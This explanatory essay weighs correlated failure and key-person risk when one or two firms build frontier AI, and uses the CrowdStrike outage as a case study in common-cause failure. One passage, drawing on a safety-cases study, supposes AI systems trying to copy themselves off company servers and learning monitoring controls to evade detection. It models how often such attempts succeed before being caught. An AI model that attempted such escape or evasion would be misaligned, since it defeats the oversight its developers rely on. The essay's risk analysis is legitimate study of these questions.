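# Correlated failure and key-person risk when one or two firms build frontier AI

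## What it means for frontier AI to sit in one or two firms

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. A small number of firms build them, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether the world is safer if one or two firms build the most capable AI or if many do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, attributed the small number of firms to high barriers to entry: a developer needs computing power, scarce skills and vast datasets, and a single leading model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

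### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The many companies that only sell products running on another firm's model are not frontier developers. "Near" has no agreed cut-off, which is one reason counts of frontier developers differ. In this debate, a catastrophe is irreversible harm on a society-wide or global scale caused by an AI system or by someone misusing one.

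Correlated failures occur together more often than if they were independent. For example, two neighbours' cellars tend to flood on the same night because the same rain falls on both. A common cause is a single fault, supplier, method or belief that makes several systems fail together, as when a power cut stops the fridge, oven and router at once.

Monoculture is reliance by many users or organisations on the same system or on nearly identical ones. A valley that plants a single variety of potato, for example, can lose its whole harvest to one blight. Key-person risk is the risk an organisation faces when its conduct or survival depends on one person or a few people, as when a restaurant with only one cook closes because the cook falls ill. The two can occur separately. Ten AI firms, each controlled by its founder, would have a lot of key-person risk even if customers were spread evenly among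 them.

### How concentrated the frontier was in late 2026

Frontier AI is most concentrated when measured by revenue. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They cite an outside estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, rising towards $200 billion, so the two firms took between half and three fifths of the total. Other specialist model developers, including the Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral, each earned less than $1 billion a year at the last count. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

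Later figures fit the August estimate. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the finance writer Pejic (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at $17 billion. The two figures are hard to compare because OpenAI books only its own share of sales through cloud platforms, while Anthropic books the full price. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is. Google hardly appears in such comparisons because it sells much of its business AI inside Google Workspace and Google Cloud.

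Computing power, or "compute", looks far less lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
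| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's interval lies inside Google DeepMind's, so nobody outside the two companies can be confident which had more. On the median estimates, no developer had even a third of the five-firm total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of all the AI chips operating worldwide, and that all five firms used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image and audio generators, and language models from smaller developers.

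AI developers do not always own the chips they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its cloud business took about half of that. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some suppliers also compete with the developers they rent to. Google rents capacity to Anthropic, and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Two competing developers may therefore depend on the same supplier, a possible common cause of failure that a count of firms would not reveal.

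The compute figures are also a year old, and the leaders have been growing faster than the rest. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, two firms that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year, while the world's total triples, hold about 80% within five years. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Whether the two firms' share keeps rising depends on how fast everyone else adds compute.

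Capability is harder to measure than money or chips, and the rankings change quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives released models a composite score on its Intelligence Index. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two laboratories at a time led the index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 points in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June. The four newcomers were SpaceXAI, Meta and two Chinese laboratories, Z AI and Moonshot AI.

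By the end of October, the top of the index had narrowed again, to two firms. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on a new version, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while Google's best model had 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. Part of the change came from the new version itself. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight but had not yet published the parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Google model and a Meta model each still came first on one of the nine component tests.

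Three weeks later, Google was back among the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5.

Other testers agree about the top two firms but disagree about the rest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was already level with Claude Fable 5.1 in October on Epoch AI's own capability index, just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the time Hong (2026) wrote *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology,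 and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poorly at software engineering. An Anthropic or OpenAI model leads on each of these autumn measures, but the two firms' lead over Google depends on the test and the month.

Pejic nonetheless describes a "two-horse race" between a different pair, Anthropic and Google, based on which firms can keep funding their work. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut, and Google has its own chips, cloud and distribution. OpenAI's operating losses were 24 times Anthropic's in the last quarter, and it has no comparable access to public investors. This is an investment commentator's forecast, and OpenAI's models still ranked first or second when he made it. But it shows how the frontier could remain in the hands of two firms even if one of them were replaced.

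Open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, trail the leading firms' models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put the Chinese models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Z AI's GLM-5.3, was at least six months behind closed models.

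"One or two firms" is a fair description of late 2026 by revenue, a defensible one by capability and a poor one by compute. That may change. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) argues that market structure "is not settled" and depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. He combines these two factors into four scenarios, ranging from cheap generic models that many firms can make to a frontier that only the largest technology companies can afford. All four carry a risk of excessive concentration somewhere, and chip and compute suppliers do well in each. Even if many firms build frontier models, they could still depend on a handful of these suppliers.

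### Three sources of failure and two kinds of harm

Engineering mistakes are the most familiar way for a developer to fail. A team might train a model towards the wrong goal, miss a dangerous ability in testing, leave a security gap that lets a thief copy the model, or release an update with a bug. These failures are unintended, and better testing might have caught them.

A governance breakdown is a failure in the arrangements for who may decide and who may overrule, and it can happen while the software works properly. Either the people entitled to make a decision cannot enforce it, or two groups each believe the decision is theirs. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

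Even when engineers report accurately and the board functions, a firm's leaders can release a system too early because they underrate its risks or hold a mistaken theory of what makes it safe. Key-person risk mostly concerns failures of governance and judgment. Separating these from technical failures matters when comparing one developer with two, because a second developer has its own board and chief executive but may well have learned its training methods from the same papers as the first.

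The harm that follows also comes in two kinds. The first is a catastrophe that starts at a developer, such as people losing control of a system or an attacker stealing one and using it to cause mass casualties. People who have never used an AI product are as exposed as anyone else, and a rival's safe model does little to help once the damage is irreversible.

The other is the loss of a service that many people depend on. It can be very large without being a catastrophe, since engineers can usually restore the service, as they did after a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that applications in health care, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, most of them American or Chinese, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application built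 on it. The previous year's report found little research on how to predict or mitigate such single points of failure in AI.

Which measure of concentration matters depends on the harm. Revenue is a rough guide to who would suffer in an outage, because customers pay for what they use. A substitute three months behind the leader might serve most of those customers well enough if they could switch in time. For a catastrophe, capability matters more than market share. Two or three firms can cross a dangerous capability threshold that lies at the frontier, but if the threshold lies where the frontier stood six months ago, anyone with enough hardware to run an open-weight model may be able to cross it too.

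People who want more developers argue that if the world relies on one or two firms for frontier AI, it is exposed to those firms' bugs, boardroom fights and blind spots, and has nothing to fall back on when one of them fails. They also argue that independent developers have the skill and motive to notice another firm's errors before they do damage.

People who want fewer developers answer that a single careless one could cause a catastrophe, so each additional developer raises the risk. They add that rivalry makes each developer less careful, since a competitor can pull ahead during a month spent on testing.

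## How the number of developers changes the probability of failure

Both sides can be right because they are worried about different events. Adding developers makes it more likely that at least one fails and less likely that all of them fail.

### One failure or all of them

Suppose there are n developers. Each has the same probability p of failing over some period, and one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Each developer gets through the period safely with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one has failed:

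P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The probability that they all fail is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(all fail) = p^n

With a single developer, both formulas give p. With five developers and p = 2%, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. That is a little under five times 2%, because sometimes two or more fail in the same period. The chance that all five fail is about three in a billion. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has measured p for an AI developer.

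Engineers call an arrangement a series system if one component's failure is enough to cause the harm, and a parallel system if the harm occurs only when every component fails. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, describes both models and an intermediate one in which at least r of the n components must work for the system to work.

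The series model applies when an AI system escapes its developer's control or when someone uses a stolen AI system to help make a weapon, because the other four developers' safe systems cannot undo the damage. The parallel model applies to the loss of every trustworthy provider of an AI service, because a hospital that can switch suppliers needs only one that still works.

Many outages probably fall in between. If any four of the five providers had enough capacity to serve customers but three did not, the chance of serious trouble would be about 0.4%, far higher than the three in a billion chance that all five fail. Size matters too, because OpenAI and Anthropic took more than half of the industry's revenue in 2026. For many customers, the relevant event may be the failure of those two firms, however many smaller ones remain. If each had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of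 both failing would be 0.04%.

### When developers share a cause

Assuming that failures are independent is convenient but often wrong. Standards for safety equipment now require engineers to allow for common causes, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failure rate into a part from its own causes and a part from causes common to all the components. β is the fraction of the total rate that comes from common causes. At β = 0 the components fail independently, and at β = 1 they only fail together.

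Here is the same idea applied to developers. A common cause strikes with probability βp and makes every developer fail. Separately, each developer fails from causes of its own with probability (1 − β)p. A period without any failure requires the common cause to stay away and all n developers to avoid their own mistakes, so:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^n

All of them fail if the common cause strikes, or if it does not and each one happens to fail separately:

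P(all fail) = βp + (1 − βp)((1 − β)p)^n

With five developers and p = 2%, the results are as follows.

| Shared fraction (β) | At least one of five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Correlation makes a series harm less likely because it clusters failures, leaving more periods with none. The same clustering makes a parallel harm more likely because backups tend to fail along with whatever they were meant to replace.

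When five developers share a tenth of their risk, the chance that at least one fails falls by less than one percentage point, while the chance that all five fail rises more than 600,000 times. A small overlap therefore greatly weakens the argument that extra developers serve as backups, but barely weakens the argument that they are extra sources of danger.

Because the developers share some of their risk, the chance that all of them fail cannot drop below βp, however many there are. If they share half their risk, a second developer cuts that chance from 2% to 1.01%, and adding three more only lowers it to 1.00%. Going from two developers to five also raises the chance of at least one failure from 3.0% to 5.9%. On these assumptions, the second developer provides nearly all of the backup benefit, while each further one makes a failure somewhere more likely. This favours a small number of developers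 over a large one, though not one over two. The result would be different if customers needed several providers at once.

Slides by Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist by Humphreys that gives values of β for hardware from 0.1% to 30%, depending on how similar and how well separated the components are, how good the procedures are and how well staff are trained. The international standard IEC 61508 gives 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make a safety decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on the decision. The Humphreys scores come from expert judgment, and the slides report criticism that the IEC scores seem arbitrary. Several of the similarities that make components fail together, such as the same design, software or procedures, have obvious counterparts among AI developers. But neither range transfers to AI companies, so researchers have to measure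 how often different firms' models fail together.

Each row of the table holds p at 2%, so a larger shared risk comes with a smaller private one. The table therefore doesn't show that shared flaws are good for safety. Fixing a shared flaw lowers p. If five developers share half their risk and someone removes the common cause, each is left with a 1% risk of its own, and the chance of at least one failure falls from 5.9% to 4.9%.

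The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause brings down every component. A fault at a cloud supplier might affect only two of five developers. In such cases, the true chance that all five fail is lower than the figure in the table.

### Whether another developer adds risk or divides it

The analysis so far assumes that p stays the same as n grows, but rivalry might raise p by making each developer hurry. Even if rivalry had no effect, a fifth developer might not add a full extra share of risk.

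The blog post *marginal risk is bs* treats risk as simply additive. Each new frontier system is another chance to get it wrong, and if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total goes up by 10%. The alternative view is that the world does a fixed amount of dangerous AI work, and extra firms just split it between them.

Economists usually model this with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already. Hazards can be added together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts a cumulative hazard H to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. This method gives the same result as the formula for at least one failure. If five developers each have a 2% probability of failure, each has a hazard of about 0.020. Their combined hazard is about 0.101, which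 converts back to a probability of 9.6%. If the five instead divided a single developer's hazard among themselves, the total probability would stay at 2%.

Recent models of AI competition make different choices here:

- In the main version of his model, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each of N laboratories one Nth of the industry's hazard, so five laboratories moving at a given pace are exactly as dangerous as one. This isolates the effect of competition. Gan says plainly that it does not estimate how much physical risk another laboratory would add.
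- In an alternative version, Gan fixes the hazard per laboratory. Each laboratory may then choose to move more slowly as others join, but total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one laboratory to five.
- *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has two firms and measures danger by how far the more advanced one has outrun a safety threshold. The firm behind adds no danger simply by existing. It matters only if it changes how fast the frontier moves.
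- Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms still raises the risk, but only because they spend more of it on speed.

These are modeling assumptions, so none of them settles the question. Which one is closest to the truth probably depends on the source of the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of using a powerful model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which depends on how far the frontier moves.

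The risk from training seems mostly to add up across developers, because five developers training their own frontier models are running five experiments, any of which could have unexpected results. The risk of theft also seems to add up, since a thief can try all five companies and needs only one with poor security. But if the danger from use depends on how many copies of a model are running, and customers need a fixed number of copies, it makes little difference whether one firm runs them all or five firms run a fifth each. A firm that attracts new customers and buys more chips would increase the total, while one that takes customers and chips from its competitors would mostly spread the same copies across more firms.

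Suppose half of a single developer's hazard adds up as developers are added, and the other half comes from a fixed amount of activity that firms divide among themselves. Five developers would then have three times the hazard of one, and the chance of at least one failure would be 5.9%. This matches the earlier result for developers who share half their risk, because a common cause and a fixed amount of activity each count once however many developers there are. The two cases differ in how well the developers can back each other up. Firms that divide a market can still fail independently, so the chance of losing all five at once stays tiny.

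### When the risk is already high

If p is small, each extra developer adds nearly p to the total risk. The nth developer matters only if the n − 1 before it have all avoided failure, so it raises the chance of at least one failure by p(1 − p)^(n−1). At p = 2%, the fifth developer adds 1.8 percentage points. At p = 50%, it adds only 3.1 points, because the first four have already brought the total to 94% and a catastrophe would probably happen even without the fifth.

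A reader's comment under *marginal risk is bs* makes this point with a more pessimistic example. Each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could kill everyone. The first to build it determines the outcome, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough by then. The chance of doom is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds 2.9 points. By the same arithmetic, the first developer adds 72 points and the second adds 14.4.

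That example differs slightly from a true series system because only the first arrival counts. The risk can therefore never exceed 90%, and extra developers add risk only by making it more likely that somebody arrives. In a true series system, every developer gets its own chance to fail, so the total risk approaches certainty as developers are added. In both cases, the number of developers matters less once the danger from each is very high.

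The number of developers matters most when each developer's probability of failure, p, is moderate. Going from one independent developer to five raises the chance of at least one failure by 7.6 points when p is 2%, by 53 points when p is 33%, and by only 10 points when p is 90%. The argument for limiting the number of developers is therefore weakest for people who think that any developer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For them, only having no developers would reduce the risk much, unless someone can make each developer far safer. With five developers at 50% each, removing one reduces the chance of at least one failure from 97% to 94%, while halving the risk at all five reduces it to 76%.

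This creates a problem for safety policies based on marginal risk, which is the danger one company adds to what others already create. The worse the other companies behave, the smaller any one company's contribution looks. *marginal risk is bs* compares this to a biology laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that a second laboratory is just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The overdetermination argument is correct about how much difference a single withdrawal makes, but it does not excuse a company that stays, because every company could use the same excuse at the same time.

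### Repeated chances and near misses

The formulas must also specify a time period. If p stays at 2% a year, one developer working for five years has the same 9.6% risk as five developers working for one year. Over ten years, the risk is 18% with one developer and 64% with five. One developer working slowly is therefore not necessarily safer than several that finish quickly, unless it uses the extra time to learn.

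Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a catastrophe could happen at many stages of AI development, including long after the first systems that match people at every kind of thinking. A first system might be safe enough and a more powerful successor might not be, so the danger could keep coming back. The paper also lists several largely independent routes to catastrophe, which raise the total probability in the same way that independent developers do. Some of these routes do not require any developer to fail in the ordinary sense, so counting developers helps little in estimating their probability. For example, one country might start a war to stop another from getting powerful AI first, or people might gradually hand over control to systems that each do what their users ask.

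Repetition also gives people a chance to react, which the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n ignores. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, calls the formula "naive" because developers see failed attempts and respond to them. If a company catches one of its systems trying to copy itself off the company's servers, it will probably not leave thousands of similar systems running as before. In that study, n counts subsystems run by a single developer, such as a model together with the software that monitors it.

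They consider a strict response, in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches a competent attempt at catastrophe. The question is then whether an attempt succeeds before one is caught. If attempts are independent of each other, the probability is:

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Attempts that neither succeed nor get caught don't affect the AI's eventual chance of success, because they only postpone the result. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and an 18% chance of being caught, the AI has a 10% chance of eventually succeeding, however many times it tries. Under the naive formula, 50 attempts would give it a 64% chance. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts are not independent, since a system that fails without getting caught may learn about the controls and do better next time. Systems that all act at once could also succeed before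 anyone has time to respond.

The objection is weaker when n is the number of companies. A company's management can shut down all of its own systems but not its competitors'. A near miss at one company protects the others only if that company notices and discloses it, and the others believe the report and act on it.

Even then, five developers offer few opportunities to learn. If they take the same dangerous step one after another, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and an 8% chance of a near miss, the total risk of catastrophe is 9.6% when nobody learns from near misses. If everyone fixes the problem completely after any near miss, the risk falls only to 8.2%. If near misses are much more common, at 38% per developer, it falls to 4.6%. If all five take the step at the same moment, nobody learns in time and the risk stays at 9.6%. The strength of the objection therefore depends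 on whether minor accidents are far more frequent than catastrophes and tend to come before them.

Developers learn most from one another when they share the same flaws, which complicates the earlier result that correlation weakens backups. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or spend a period testing it. A release shows whether the technology is safe. If the two firms' risks are perfectly correlated, a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether its own system is safe. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish common causes that hit every component at once from those that build up over time. If a shared flaw appears at one developer a month before it would harm the other four, they may be able to repair it, and the chance that all five fail is lower than the beta-factor model implies.

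In the model by Choi and colleagues, however, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk, so neither releases a system and neither learns anything. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty product, but nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped human control. Other developers would have to learn about that kind of failure from a near miss.

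## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The outage is one of the best-documented examples of common-cause failure, because CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its mistake.

### How one file crashed the computers

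CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, tries to detect and stop attacks on a computer. Its program on each machine, which CrowdStrike calls a sensor, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and every other program. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this lets the sensor see programs start and files change anywhere on the machine, block harmful ones, and load early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. But a serious error in the kernel usually stops the whole computer, while the same error in a word processor would close only the word processor.

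CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small files of detection rules describing new attack techniques, without staging their release. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files were meant for responding quickly to new threats and contained data for the sensor to read, not program code.

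The error dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The definition file for the detection rules listed 21 inputs that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for more than four months because every rule that CrowdStrike issued had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the sensor never looked for the missing input.

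On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules in a file numbered 291. One of them required a particular value for the 21st item in a list, but the list had only 20 items. The sensor read the data beyond the end of the list and treated it as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed with a blue error screen.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the error |
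|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the 21 listed fields with the 20 supplied |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier rules sent to customers | None used the 21st field |
| Validation of the new rules | The validator relied on the definition file, which listed 21 fields |
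| The sensor itself | It did not check whether the list had a 21st item before reading it |

Most of these checks had the same gap, so they were less independent than they appeared. None of the tests, the stress test or the earlier releases exercised the 21st field, and the validator relied on the file that contained the mistake. CrowdStrike then released the new rules without running them on a sensor, because it trusted the earlier tests, the validator and the four successful releases.

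CrowdStrike also puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the rule files current at the time. Certification in February therefore could not catch a problem in a file that CrowdStrike wrote in July.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Any Windows machine that was online in that period and running version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor could receive it. Customers who stayed a version behind were still exposed if that version was 7.11 or later.

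Withdrawing the faulty file did not remove it from machines that had already downloaded it. The sensor loaded early in start-up, so many of them crashed again soon after restarting. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to download the replacement. Someone had to start the machine in Windows' restricted "safe mode", delete the faulty file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they might need a recovery key first.

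### Damage and recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reported that nearly 24,000 organisations were CrowdStrike customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500.

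*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, estimates that the outage disrupted 124 of 499 companies, excluding Microsoft. These included all six airlines and about three quarters of the health care companies and banks. Parametrix estimated average losses of $143 million per airline and $6 million per manufacturer (Claims Journal, 2024). Health care and banking together bore 57% of the losses, although they earned only 20% of the group's revenue.

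Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Guy Carpenter reported its own figure and one from Guidewire Cyence, which models cyber risk. CyberCube, another modelling firm, thought the outage could be the largest single insured loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
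| Guidewire Cyence | Economic losses | $1–3 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured losses of the Fortune 500 | $0.54–1.08 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $0.3–1 billion |

Parametrix's loss estimate for 499 companies is well above Guidewire Cyence's highest figure for economic losses, so even the size of the direct loss is uncertain. All of these figures are model estimates from the first weeks after the outage, not totals of actual claims. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and so may benefit from a high estimate, but its figure excludes losses at companies that depended on the ones it counted.

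Hospitals provide more direct evidence. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from internet scans of American hospital networks that were already under way to detect ransomware attacks. On 19 July, systems stopped responding at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, the researchers judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring a fetus. Most hospital services returned within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans could not show whether staff had found another way to work, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

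Staff at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, describe their recovery from the outage in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025). They recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of the organisation's 14,500 devices. Once the corrected file was available, restarting fixed most of the affected devices, and staff were told to try it twice, but technicians had to repair 729 devices by hand. ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours and closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first reports.

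ECU Health was also lucky with the timing. The file arrived just after midnight, when many of the servers that deliver patient records were not in use, so enough of them survived to keep the records available. Nurses could use recently issued mobile phones to give medication when nearby computers were down.

Other organisations took much longer to recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights, disrupting the plans of 1.3 million passengers, and did not resume normal operations until 25 July. Other American airlines recovered sooner. By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

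### What made the outage so large

CrowdStrike had about 15% of the security software market in 2023, according to a figure from the research firm Gartner cited in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That share limited how many machines could crash, but the concentration that mattered was within particular industries and organisations. A hospital may install the same security product on every Windows computer, whatever that product's share of the world market.

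Kernel access made the error much more severe. A bad memory read in an ordinary program would probably have crashed only that program and left the computer usable. Guy Carpenter notes that most software suppliers lack this level of access, so most faulty updates cannot do the same kind of damage.

The biggest reason so many computers crashed was probably that CrowdStrike sent the file to all of them at once. The fault appeared almost as soon as a machine loaded the file, so sending it to a small group of customers first would have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waited a few hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, even with the same market share and kernel access.

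The need for manual repair mainly prolonged the outage. Parametrix found that industries with many physical computers recovered more slowly than those that relied on the cloud. At ECU Health, for example, some servers load a fresh copy of their software whenever they restart, so restarting repaired them, but a workstation beside a hospital bed might need a visit from a technician. The difference between Delta and its competitors suggests that recovery also depended on the customer.

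Windows computers without Falcon did not crash. Neither did Macs or Linux machines, because they do not use file 291, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Parametrix found that software companies, which run much of their business on Linux, suffered less than most other industries. About 700 of the 6,000 technology companies it monitors reported an interruption that day, compared with around 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier cloud outages had affected more than 1,000.

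The surviving machines show that running different software can protect against a shared fault, but only if the machines that still work can take over from those that have failed. ECU Health's phones could take over some tasks, but a working laptop in an airline's marketing department cannot schedule flight crews. An organisation can also lose a service because a supplier's machines have crashed, even if all its own computers still work.

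### The monoculture debate

Security researchers had been arguing about this kind of dependence for two decades. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance of personal computing was a danger to society. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had pressed American and European regulators to act against Microsoft.

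The paper distinguishes two ways a computer attack can threaten a whole society. An attacker can disable something unique and essential, such as an air traffic control system, which a government can defend by concentrating money and experts on it. An attack can also spread from one ordinary computer to the next, as the Nimda and Slammer worms did. Worms spread easily when nearly every machine has the same weaknesses.

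Geer and colleagues then distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects well against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works equally well on the spare. Protection against a shared weakness requires a different kind of computer. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in government or in any critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish technical details that would help customers switch to competing products.

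Soon after the paper appeared, Geer lost his job at a security firm that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved. The objections to his argument fall into three groups.

Diversity in computer systems is expensive. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that organisations standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining their systems. Airlines likewise limit the number of aircraft types they fly, even though a design defect could ground all aircraft of one type.

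**Variety creates more weaknesses to defend.** RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that staff who run two operating systems have to watch for flaws in both. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two systems run by people with less expertise, and that an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

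A little diversity does not help much. In a debate reported in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004), Microsoft's Scott Charney observed that the Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the whole network. He concluded that the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. Schneier agreed that "two is little better than one", but thought computing was less uniform than Geer's argument implied, because two Windows machines could have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs.

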